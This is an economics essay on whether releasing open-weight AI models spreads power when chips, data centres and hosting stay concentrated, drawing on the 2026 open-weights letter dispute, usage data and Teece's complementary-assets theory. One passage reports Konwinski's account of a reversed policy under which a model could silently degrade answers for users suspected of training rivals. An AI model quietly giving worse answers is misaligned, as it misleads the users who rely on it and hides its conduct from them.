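# Does Opening AI Software Decentralize Power When the Physical Complements Stay Concentrated?

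## The claim that open AI software spreads power, and the argument against it

Open-weight AI is software that its developer publishes for anyone to copy and run. Supporters say this spreads power because no company can keep the software to itself. Sceptics answer that the software is useless without chips, data centres and, in a robot, motors and gears, none of which can be copied for free. Economists have argued for decades over who profits from easily copied inventions. In July and August 2026 the question became a public dispute among American technology companies.

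A *model* is a program that learns its task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. During training, computers feed it large amounts of text, images or recorded movements and adjust billions of numbers inside it to improve its predictions. These numbers are called *weights*, and they are stored in an ordinary file. If the developer keeps the file private and sells the model's answers over the internet, the model is closed. Publishing the file makes it an *open-weights* model, though developers vary in how much else they release.

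Copying the file costs almost nothing, but using it costs money every time, because a computer has to run the user's question through those billions of numbers to produce each word of the answer. Economists call two goods *complements* when each is worth more alongside the other, as printers and ink are. The physical complements of a language model are accelerators (chips built for this arithmetic), the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Software that controls a robot needs both computing and the robot itself.

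### The quarrel of July and August 2026

Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, triggered the dispute. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs over alleged distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict open models. They argued that open weights strengthen competition, which keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands".

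In their account, open models make it easier to enter the market, because a start-up or a university can build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and need not pay top prices for routine tasks. Once many firms are adapting and hosting the same models, competition spreads from the developers to "cloud chips, applications, and services". A customer who holds the weights can also change suppliers and keep what it has built. Scott notes in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August.

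Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and keeps their weights private, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July. He denied ever having sought a ban and agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good that costs nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". Most of the sceptical argument concerns this exception for compute, meaning computing capacity.

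He spelled it out in August in an exchange with Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management. Baker had said on the *All-In* podcast that, according to people he trusted, Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic flatly denied it. Baker thanked the employee who corrected him and went on to the larger point in a long post on X. *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026) reproduces the post in Chinese.

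Baker reasoned that if AI may be dangerous, society can either use regulation to concentrate it among a few chosen companies and politicians or distribute it widely. He thought there were reasonable arguments for both but firmly supported distribution. He argued that many AI systems could keep one another in check, as people do, and that the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one shares his values. He quoted Mark Zuckerberg, who in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* rejects the view that the dangers of AI can be met only by "an extreme concentration of power". The newsletter mtslive summarized the disagreement as whether AI is too dangerous to distribute or too dangerous to centralize, and found that choice a little black and white. Baker is concerned with who governs AI and hardly discusses who profits from it.

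Amodei replied on 15 August that Baker had posed "a false choice". He argued that AI tends to concentrate power whatever regulators do, because of the scaling laws, by which models improve predictably as their makers use more computation. He said open weights help some, but "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips", by which he meant roughly the leading labs, plus perhaps the hardware providers. He preferred rules that are strictest for the leaders and leave room for open models, and compared fair institutions to courts, which protect the weak better than a mob does. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) puts the worry about scale in historical terms, noting that computers got smaller and more widely distributed after the mainframe era, whereas AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres.

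Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, argues for distribution from a research perspective. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can reach the most advanced work only by joining one of a few secretive labs. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when users appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski was troubled that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. He thinks safety comes from error correction, so more researchers should be able to look for errors. He points to the internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open to all, and whole industries grew on top of them.

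Yet Konwinski also wants a research commons with frontier-scale compute, funded partly by public and philanthropic money, though he concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest labs. The industry letter likewise includes a request that policymakers expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers. The two sides are closer on the facts than their tone suggests, since both accept that weights are of limited use without compute. They disagree about how much the remaining dependence on compute matters, and whether rules or wider access should address it.

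On 12 September, Gold (2026) made a bolder proposal in *An open letter to Dario*. He asked Amodei to support a law requiring open weights for any model a company offers to the public, but not for internal or research models. The proposal is a useful limiting case because, if every public model were free to copy, any remaining concentration would have to come from unreleased models, customer relationships and the machines.

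### Who stood to gain

Nearly everyone in the dispute had a financial stake in it. Nvidia and AMD sell chips that open models run on. CoreWeave rents out such chips by the hour, as do Microsoft, Google and Amazon among their other businesses. All six signed, as did Atreides Management, SpaceX, in which Baker was an early investor, and both of the companies Konwinski co-founded. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, most of the economic value in the first few years of AI went to compute, above all to Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the makers of memory. Anthropic and OpenAI, meanwhile, together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open competitors, mostly Chinese, then turned into commodities.

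Anthropic, by contrast, had a financial interest in closed models. It was selling access to them at a rate of about $65 billion a year, as Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026), and was preparing to list its shares. David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser, accused the company of regulatory capture, meaning the use of rules to shut out competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American labs from competition, but said this had never been his aim. He also pointed to the California safety law SB 53, which Anthropic supported and which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

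Companies' positions on open models don't always match their commercial interests. Google and OpenAI signed the open-weights letter late, although both still depend on selling closed models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amazon signed while being Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). But signing required little, since the letter doesn't commit any signatory to publishing its best model. The chip sellers' enthusiasm is better evidence of how interests shape positions, because a company that sells the complement should want the software to be free. It may also be right that customers would gain.

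### Three things that "power" can mean

Much of the misunderstanding in this debate arises because "power" can mean taking the profit, being able to refuse supply, or setting the rules that others must follow. These often go together, but a company can have one without the others.

On a hypothetical island, visitors get about by taxi. A dozen residents own the cars and rent them to drivers by the day. The ferry seldom brings new cars, so rents are high and take most of the fares. Yet no single owner could stop the trade, because a driver turned away by one can rent from another. All the petrol comes from one depot, at a price the government holds close to cost. The depot's owner makes an ordinary living but could stop the taxis within a week by closing the depot. The airport manager decides which taxis may wait at the arrivals door and what they may charge, and takes no share of the fares.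 The profit, the power to cut off supply and the power to set rules therefore belong to different people.

Suppose every islander now gets free navigation software. Drivers no longer need to know the back roads, so the few who do lose the extra pay they earned for it. Because more people can drive, more of them want a car for the day, and the car owners may well raise the rents. Passengers may also gain from shorter waits, but the depot and the arrivals door stay the same.

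The same separation shows up in AI. Kahn reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, and that the British government began to assess what losing such access would do to Britain's economy. Open weights prevent the developer and its government from cutting off access in this way, at least for models already published, because nobody can recall a file that others have downloaded. This does disperse power, whoever ends up with the profit. (Amodei considers it a danger too, since nobody can recall a harmful model either.) But the first policy Amodei recommends in the statement Anthropic published is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which, he argues, cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Open weights don't reduce a government's power to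 restrict those sales. A country cut off from new chips could keep running the models it had downloaded on the machines it already owned, but would find it hard to do much more.

Companies can also keep the power to set rules when access is wide. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, objects that in the future Zuckerberg describes, billions of people would run agents that one company supplies, on infrastructure it owns, under rules it writes. Scott sees a related problem, in which customisable models would spread through the economy but the few companies building the most advanced systems could become indispensable to writing the rules meant to restrain them.

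### The sceptical argument in five premises

The sceptics' case is easier to examine as a chain:

1. Opening a model lets anyone use the software.
2. Using it to any effect takes physical parts.
3. Few parties own those parts.
4. Those parties capture what the software's owner gives up.
5. That capture amounts to power.

Therefore opening AI software moves concentration from one place to another and does not end it.

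Each premise can fail without the others. Anyone can use an open model, almost by definition, but licences restrict some uses, and a developer may publish an older model while selling a better one. Running a model clearly requires physical parts, but how much this matters depends on the model's size. Hundreds of millions of people already have an ordinary laptop that can run a small model, but far fewer have the rack of accelerators that a large one can require.

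Whether few parties own the parts depends partly on whether renting counts as owning. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic, though others may build it and rent it to them. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026), he explains why their share is growing. A megawatt of computing capacity costs about $10 to $15 million, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one, so it can outbid almost anybody. A company that hosts a free model would struggle to bid as high, because its rivals can host the same model. If Patel is right, the concentration Amodei describes would stay largely with the labs, while cloud companies and chipmakers would take a share by renting out capacity and selling chips. The sceptical argument, as usually stated,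 does not distinguish this outcome from one in which Nvidia inherits the labs' profits.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, about capture, which comes from the economist David Teece's account of why inventors often lose out to the owners of factories and distribution. The main alternative is that users keep the gain. If free models provoke rivalry among chip and cloud suppliers, as the signatories predicted, the price of computing should fall towards its cost, leaving little for anyone to capture. But if suppliers are few and cannot expand quickly, a free model brings them more customers and lets them charge more.

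Inferring power from profit capture is unreliable because "power" has several meanings. A chipmaker with enormous profits and eager rivals may be unable to dictate terms to anyone, and a small supplier of one irreplaceable part may be able to stop an industry while earning very little. Evidence about profit margins therefore cannot settle a claim about control.

Opening AI software could reduce the concentration of power even if some of it shifts to the physical complements. Amodei wrote only that the concentration shifts "somewhat", which leaves room for it to shrink. The concentration that remains may also be temporary. The economist Christian Catalini replies to the sceptics that physical bottlenecks attract investment, in which case the question becomes how many years a bottleneck lasts.

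## What an open release hands over, and to whom

In the July dispute, nobody contested the sceptics' first premise, that opening a model lets anyone use the software. Although the licence permits wide use, many people lack the equipment and skill to put a published model to work.

### The rights, and what they are worth without a data centre

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit behind the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Its definition, quoted in Foster's *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), says people must be free to use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) notes that the definition also requires open code, architecture and training data. The paper uses a looser test, because access to the weights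 alone lets people run a model for free and so puts pressure on the prices of other models.

Each of these rights takes different resources to exercise. Sharing a model takes only bandwidth. Modifying one usually means *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a small set of one's own examples. Some methods need little computation because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a few extra ones. Running a model takes hardware in proportion to its size. Studying it is harder than studying ordinary software, because a reader can't tell from billions of numbers why the model answers as it does.

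Almost no one can afford to reproduce a model from its data, even if the developer publishes the data. The Stanford AI Index estimated that the computing to train Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B cost about $170 million (cited in Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Developers are also disclosing less. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

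In *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide an AI system into eight components, including computing hardware, data and the people who build it. Each component can be more or less open, so they argue that "open" and "closed" are the wrong categories. An open-weights release opens one component, the weights, and often part of another, the source code, but it doesn't make the hardware any more open.

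### Access to a model and control over the next one

*Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (Boudreau, 2010) distinguishes two ways to open a technology platform. The owner can grant access, so that outside firms can build products for it, or can also give up control of the platform itself. Boudreau compared 21 handheld computing systems sold between 1990 and 2004. Granting access to independent hardware firms sped up the development of new devices by as much as five times, depending on how much access the owner gave and how. Giving up control as well added a further gain, but one an order of magnitude smaller. On this evidence, an owner can get most of the gain in innovation from opening a platform while keeping the power to set its rules.

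Anyone who holds a copy of published weights controls that copy and can alter it or build a business on it, within the licence. But the developer still decides what the next version will do, when it will appear and whether anyone outside will get its weights. These decisions matter a lot because models fall behind within months. The result resembles what Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne (2008) predicted in *Opening Platforms*, where pressures on both proprietary and shared platforms lead to central control of the technology and many firms serving the users.

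Karp and O'Mahony (2021), in *From proprietary to collective governance*, found that open access did not bring in outside participants while a platform's leadership was unclear, and that contributions rose once many firms shared in governing it. This doesn't contradict Boudreau, who counted products that firms built for a platform, because Karp and O'Mahony studied work on the platform itself. Access to a model is enough to use it, but having a say in the next one requires a share in its governance, which a download doesn't give.

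### What nobody can take back

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It could do so because a hosted model runs only on computers that the provider controls. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

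With published weights, every holder has the whole model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such releases as irreversible. In August 2024 the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. ABC News reported in *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* that Stanford researchers had called it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, though Runway described the removal as the planned retirement of unmaintained research models. Users uploaded it again, and one Hugging Face page run by volunteers showed 2.36 million downloads in November 2025. In Longpre and colleagues' list of the most downloaded models added to the site between August 2024 and August 2025, two copies of the deleted model together account for 3.5% of downloads, compared with 2.8% for DeepSeek's R1.

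The developer cannot withdraw a model after an open release, and Nobel and colleagues note that it also cannot patch copies already in circulation or enforce safeguards on them. Some users welcome the lack of enforced safeguards. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, where people discuss running models at home, found members who regarded the safety filters of commercial models as paternalistic and preferred to set their own standards. An open release gives users that power, which can have good or bad effects.

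### What people without a fab gain

The best argument for open weights is that they make it easier to leave a supplier. A company that builds on a closed model accumulates prompts, tests and software connections tuned to that model's behaviour, and it loses access to the model if it leaves the supplier. With an open model, as the signatories of the July letter noted, it can change suppliers and keep the model. Even customers who never move benefit, because their supplier knows they could.

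The same freedom pushes down prices, because many hosts can sell an identical product and compete on little besides price and speed. Taboga observes that the cost of renting accelerators, rather than one vendor's wishes, limited what anyone could charge for DeepSeek R1. Providers charge by the *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1-preview.

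It is harder to show that open models force down the prices of closed ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cheapest models at each level of performance on a test of graduate-level science questions. In the middle band, closed models suddenly became cheaper while open ones did not, which suggests competition more than better technology. But rivalry among closed laboratories could also have caused the drop. Open models can also be expensive to use. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3, charged $15 per million output tokens, and K3 uses a lot of tokens. According to Taboga, running a standard set of tests on K3 cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but over three times as much as on another Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

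Privacy is a smaller but secure gain. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested open models on preparing data from long-running studies of the same people. The models ran entirely on local machines, so no personal records left the building and there was no charge per query. They reproduced researchers' scripts fairly well, though the results still needed human review. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026) describes a system that turns diagrams of queues into working simulations. Its developers avoided commercial services partly because prices, terms and models may change, which makes results hard to reproduce. They confirmed informally that the whole process runs on a desktop computer with one high-end gaming graphics card.

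Download records show how many people adapt models. Longpre and colleagues obtained Hugging Face's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads. The share of developers outside the top twenty has since grown from about 20% to more than half, even when downloads of a modified model are credited to the original's developer.

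Many of the newcomers do not train models from scratch. They compress existing models to fit on smaller machines, or add a drawing style to an image generator. The account lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for desktop computers, had the largest share of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek.

Despite all this activity, the supply of good original models could be narrowing again. Longpre and colleagues think DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen may bring a new consolidation, and Hugging Face (2026) reports that most of the trending models created in 2025 came from China or derived from a Chinese model. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. Some software automatically fetches old models it never uses, so Longpre and colleagues count only downloads of models less than a year old. A model that someone downloads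 once and runs every day for a year still counts as one download.

### What the OpenRouter figures measure

To measure actual use, researchers turn to OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to the models they choose and records the tokens and the price. Nagle and Yue combined its traffic from May to September 2025 with scores on performance tests. Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens and took more than 95% of the revenue, at roughly six times the price of open ones. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* quotes average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of about eight.

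Quality did not seem to explain the difference. Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on release and typically caught up within 13 weeks, down from 27 a year earlier. Nagle and Yue looked for cases where a customer paid for a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored better on tests. Moving those customers to the open models would have cut average prices by over 70%. They estimate that the saving across the whole market would be about $24.8 billion a year.

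That last figure comes from a platform with just under 1% of the market, and it assumes that the tests measure what customers care about. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that switching costs, trust in a brand or wariness of foreign models could explain the choice, and that they cannot separate these. Some customers also doubt the tests. The *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), a set of recommendations for physicists, estimates that open models lag by six months to a year and calls them qualitatively less useful for general work in theoretical physics. Theorists whose institutions forced them to rely on open models alone would be at a disadvantage. Customers can still switch to an open model if it is a worse tool, but fewer will.

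Usage on OpenRouter had changed within a year. Taboga estimated weekly traffic from the platform's data and separated out the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The last column of the table shows the total tokens minus those of these closed models.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models of the four US labs | Their share | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
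| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% | 44.81 |

The four laboratories' share fell sharply even though their traffic grew nearly fortyfold. Almost all of the fall came in the first half of 2026, when their tokens nearly tripled and everyone else's grew more than fifteenfold. Supporters can cite the many users open models gained, and sceptics can cite the much higher sales of the firms that kept their weights private.

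Taboga warns against comparing the 23% with Nagle and Yue's 80%. Nagle and Yue counted every closed model over five months, whereas the table covers four companies in single weeks. "Everything else" includes closed models from other developers and any open models the four published themselves, so the remaining 77% is not an open-model share. Tokens are also a poor measure of work. Kimi K3 used about 130 million output tokens on a set of tests that took the median model 63 million, so a wordy model can gain share without doing more work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in July 2026 that open models had about a third of usage and 4% of revenue. Low revenue is to be expected when competing hosts sell a free model near cost, and much of the benefit may have gone to customers.

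OpenRouter's data also exclude subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are a large part of the business, and customers who buy directly from a laboratory. Longpre and colleagues distrust the figures because the platform attracts people looking for models that they cannot easily get elsewhere, and Nagle told Eastwood that its users are more willing than most to try open models. These exclusions and the unusual mix of users make open models look more popular than they are. But the data also miss models that people run on their own machines, and Nagle and Yue leave out models that companies have fine-tuned, which probably account for a large share of the serious uses of open weights. Nobody knows how far these biases cancel out.

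### Running a model at home

Running a model on a personal computer should be the clearest case of dispersed power, because the user doesn't need a cloud company. Much of this local use depends on llama.cpp, a free program that loads a model's weights and runs the model on an ordinary machine. Popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio use it internally.

Georgi Gerganov wrote the program in March 2023, shortly after Meta released the first Llama models. Meta's code was designed for an expensive Nvidia graphics card. To produce each token, a computer has to move the model's weights from memory to the processor, and on home machines this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Storing each weight in four bits reduces the amount of data to move, though it makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with 7 billion weights then takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits in the memory of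 a normal laptop.

In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied who maintains the program. They used email addresses and profiles to work out who employed the contributors behind the 7,681 changes the project had accepted up to March 2026. Individuals' share of the changes fell from about 65% in the early months to about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took over. The companies that publish the models contributed very little. In a typical model family, the owner contributed nothing to the code that runs its model, and the core team and contributors whose employers the researchers couldn't identify did the work.

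Chipmakers, by contrast, were keen to take part. The program supports 17 kinds of hardware, and firms that have little presence in data centres, such as Apple, Intel and Qualcomm, have a real presence in it, which is a gain for competition. But Nvidia has the largest presence. Its share of the project's work on Vulkan, a shared standard meant to run on graphics chips from any maker, rose from almost nothing to about half by 2026. One of its additions works only on Nvidia hardware, and another contributor promptly asked whether a version for everyone could follow.

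In February 2026 Hugging Face hired Gerganov and the core team. The program kept its permissive licence, but the company that hosts most open models now also employs the maintainers of the most widely used tool for running them at home. Lee and colleagues conclude that local use "raises the floor of participation without necessarily raising its ceiling". They present Hugging Face as neutral ground between competing investors, noting that it reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia so that no single investor could dominate it.

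"Captured" is a strong word for what Lee and colleagues found, since they counted contributions, which they concede don't directly measure adoption or revenue. A user who dislikes where the project is heading can copy the code and carry on, and nobody can switch off a program and a model already on someone's disk. But the maintainers influence which new models will run, on which machines and how soon. A breakaway version would need people to do the work of supporting new models every month, and ggml.ai, the company Gerganov had founded to pay for that work, had investors but no lasting source of income.

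Running models at home rarely saves money, either, and people mostly do it for privacy and independence. One member of r/LocalLLaMA calculated that processing 8 billion tokens had cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online provider. Lee and colleagues put the current price of a powerful graphics card at about $3,400, so at that rate the card would pay for itself after about 70 billion tokens. That might suit somebody processing an enormous archive, but it makes no sense for a person who asks a few questions a day. Another member reckoned that Apple hardware would take six years to pay off.

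### Who can turn weights into something that works

The first limit on who can run an open model is its size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which even at four bits each would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, far beyond any home computer. Few of the open models that rival the best closed ones are therefore small enough for anyone to run. Using the large ones requires renting or buying a rack of accelerators, or paying a host that has one. Even Moonshot, which released K3, stopped taking new subscribers within days of the release because it lacked the capacity to serve them.

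Skill also limits who can make use of an open release. Taboga points out that, besides the weights, a working service needs software to manage the model, connections to tools and current information, machines to serve it reliably, and somebody who answers for failures. He concludes that the people who can build such a service from published weights are an important but small subset of AI buyers.

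Survey evidence partly supports him. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey by SlashData and Mozilla of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had put them into live products, compared with 63% for closed models. Developers complained about deployment, maintenance and the cost of infrastructure, and seldom about the quality of the models.

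Larger companies were more likely than small ones to have closed models in live products (73% against 54%), while the rate for open models hardly varied with company size. SlashData infers that money and expertise cannot be the obstacle to using open models, since big firms would have overcome it. That doesn't quite follow, because big firms may be able to run open models but have little reason to. They can also best afford closed models, and they tend to want a supplier they can hold liable.

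Most people who benefit from open weights will do so through somebody else's machines, and the first premise still holds in that form. They can choose among hosts, whereas a closed model is available only from one company and perhaps its cloud partners. They depend on the hosts as a group but on no particular one, much as the island's taxi drivers depended on the car owners. How much that protects them depends on how many hosts there are and whose chips those hosts have to buy.

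Hosts needn't be commercial. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) acknowledges that running an open model locally can take substantial computing resources and expertise, and points scientists to the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart. These services run widely used open models on shared machines and let researchers examine, for free, what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, which even paying customers of a closed model can't do.

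## Complementary assets: why inventors often lose to the owners of factories and distribution

Most people will use open models on somebody else's machines, and sceptics expect the owners of those machines to collect the income that developers give up. Their reasoning goes back to *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986; later revised as the book chapter *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*), which explains why innovating firms often earn little from their inventions while customers, imitators and other companies profit. Teece argued that who profits depends on how easy the invention is to copy, whether the industry has settled on a design, and who owns the other things the invention needs.

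### How the theory works

Teece calls the conditions that protect an invention from copying its *appropriability regime*. The regime is tight when the technology or the law shields the inventor well, as with the secret formula for Coca-Cola syrup. It is loose when almost nothing does, as with the simplex algorithm, a published mathematical method for making the best use of limited resources. Patents help less than people expect, because competitors can often design around them cheaply. Knowledge that someone can write down leaks more easily than skill that a person has to demonstrate, and a file of model weights is close to the extreme case of written-down knowledge.

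In a young industry, firms compete with very different designs, and few buy expensive specialized tooling because nobody knows which design will win. Eventually buyers settle on a *dominant design*, such as the Model T Ford or the Douglas DC-3 airliner. Firms then compete on price, and large factories and wide distribution matter much more. An inventor who backed the wrong design may be unable to switch. De Havilland's Comet jet entered airline service several years before Boeing's 707, but it had technical and commercial flaws, and the company could not convert to the design that won.

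*Complementary assets* are the manufacturing, distribution, servicing and other technology that an invention needs before it can earn money. Generic assets are general-purpose, like most of the equipment for making running shoes, apart from the moulds for the soles. An asset is specialized when it depends on the invention or the invention depends on it, and cospecialized when both are true. Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops equipped for it, and those shops needed Mazda to keep selling rotary engines. Container shipping depended more on trucks than truckers did on containers, because a trucker could switch to flatbed trailers at little cost.

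Dependence affects bargaining. A supplier that buys equipment useful for only one partner's product loses that money if the partnership fails, so it will want a guarantee first. Canon, for example, agreed to help develop Apple's LaserWriter printer only after Apple promised to buy a certain number of copier engines.

### EMI's scanner and Royal Crown's diet cola

Teece's main example is EMI, a British company that made records, films and electronics. Godfrey Hounsfield, one of its engineers, invented the CT scanner, which combines X-rays into cross-sectional images of the body. EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. The machine was far more sophisticated than ordinary hospital equipment, and hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. Competitors could also take a scanner apart and copy its essential features. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical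 equipment, employed service staff and had a reputation with hospitals. GE began taking orders in 1976. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and GE soon overtook Technicare.

In October 1979 Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention. That year the collapse of its scanner business drove EMI into a rescue by Thorn Electrical Industries. GE later bought the former EMI scanner operation.

Teece thinks EMI's strategic error was failing to find a partner such as Siemens. But the market also shrank just as rivals arrived, because in 1977 the Carter administration began requiring federal approval for expensive hospital equipment. EMI did have some legal protection, since courts later upheld some of its patent claims and royalties kept coming in. The case fits the theory, but we can't tell how much of EMI's failure was due to the missing service network.

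Royal Crown, a small American drinks company, was the first to sell cola in a can and the first to sell diet cola. Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately. Teece does not explain why Royal Crown gained so little, but his theory suggests a reason. A secret formula can protect the taste of a drink but not the idea of selling cola without sugar. Once diet cola was on sale, success depended on bottling plants, delivery trucks, shelf space and brand recognition, and Coca-Cola and Pepsi had far more of each.

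### The prediction

Teece predicts that if anyone can copy an invention, but selling it takes specialized assets that only a few firms own, those firms will get the upper hand. He writes that in the rare case where they have an airtight monopoly, "all of the profits from the innovation could conceivably accrue" to them. *Appropriability Strategies to Capture Value from Innovation* (Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel, 2016) compares the case of easy copying and concentrated assets with three others.

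| | Complementary assets are generic | Complementary assets are specialized |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to copy** | Customers capture most of the value (a better mousetrap) | Owners of the assets capture the largest share (TiVo) |
| **Hard to copy** | The innovator captures most of the value (chip designers that hire foundries) | The innovator and the owners share it (biotechnology and drug companies) |

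TiVo launched a digital television recorder in 1999. It combined known parts, so rivals could easily copy it. Cable and satellite companies offered their own recorders with their television contracts. TiVo made a profit only occasionally, partly from patent lawsuits.

Sceptics of open AI assume that it belongs in the top right of the table, with TiVo. Supporters assume it belongs in the top left, where the invention is just as easy to copy but customers keep most of the value. The two sides therefore disagree about the complementary assets, but both can accept the rest of Teece's theory.

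### When the inventor gives up protection on purpose

A developer that publishes weights gives up its protection deliberately, unlike EMI, which did not choose to let GE copy its scanner. This can make business sense. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel observe that a firm with specialized complementary assets may want weaker protection for its invention. Their example is Tesla, which in 2014 promised not to sue companies that used its patents in good faith, possibly to encourage others to adopt its technology as a standard. Pisano and Teece list putting information into the public domain as one way managers can keep more of the profit.

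*Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) describes how AT&T licensed the transistor, developed at its Bell Labs, widely and almost free of royalties. Because AT&T was a large buyer of telephone equipment, it apparently expected to gain from competition among the licensees.

An inventor can also profit by buying the complement before releasing the invention. Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794, lost his profits in lawsuits against copiers. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney could have bought land, since he could have foreseen that the gin would raise its value. Similarly, a developer that owns computing capacity, or shares in a company that does, could make money from a free model.

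So the consequences of an open release depend on what else the developer owns. Alibaba publishes the Qwen models and also runs a large cloud business, so a popular free model can bring it cloud customers. Moonshot mainly sells access to its own models. When it ran out of capacity to serve Kimi K3, customers could pay another host to run the same model. Moonshot's position is closer to EMI's, although Moonshot chose that position.

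An open release rarely gives away everything, however. The developer usually keeps its know-how, much of which Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj describe in *Old Moats for New Models* as a craft that engineers learn by trial and error. Because the method for making the next model stays fairly well protected, the theory predicts that the developer will lose the income from the published model sooner than its lead in making new ones. Meta did roughly the reverse of a typical open release with its OPT model in 2022, when it published detailed training logs but did not release the largest version's weights to the public.

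### Chips, actuators, magnets and warehouses

Teece's categories describe an asset in relation to a particular innovation. For AI's physical complements, that innovation is a published model or, in a robot, published control software.

A **cloud accelerator** is specialized. Engineers designed it for the arithmetic of AI models, and it would struggle to earn back its cost doing anything else. A large model needs accelerators to run at a useful speed, but an accelerator can run any of thousands of models, so its owner doesn't depend on any single developer. A start-up choosing among clouds can reasonably treat accelerators as generic, since it can rent them by the hour from many firms, just as a shoe company can hire a factory. But Teece thinks generic assets pose no problem because firms can easily add more of them at little risk, and nobody can add accelerators quickly when the fabs that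 make them are full.

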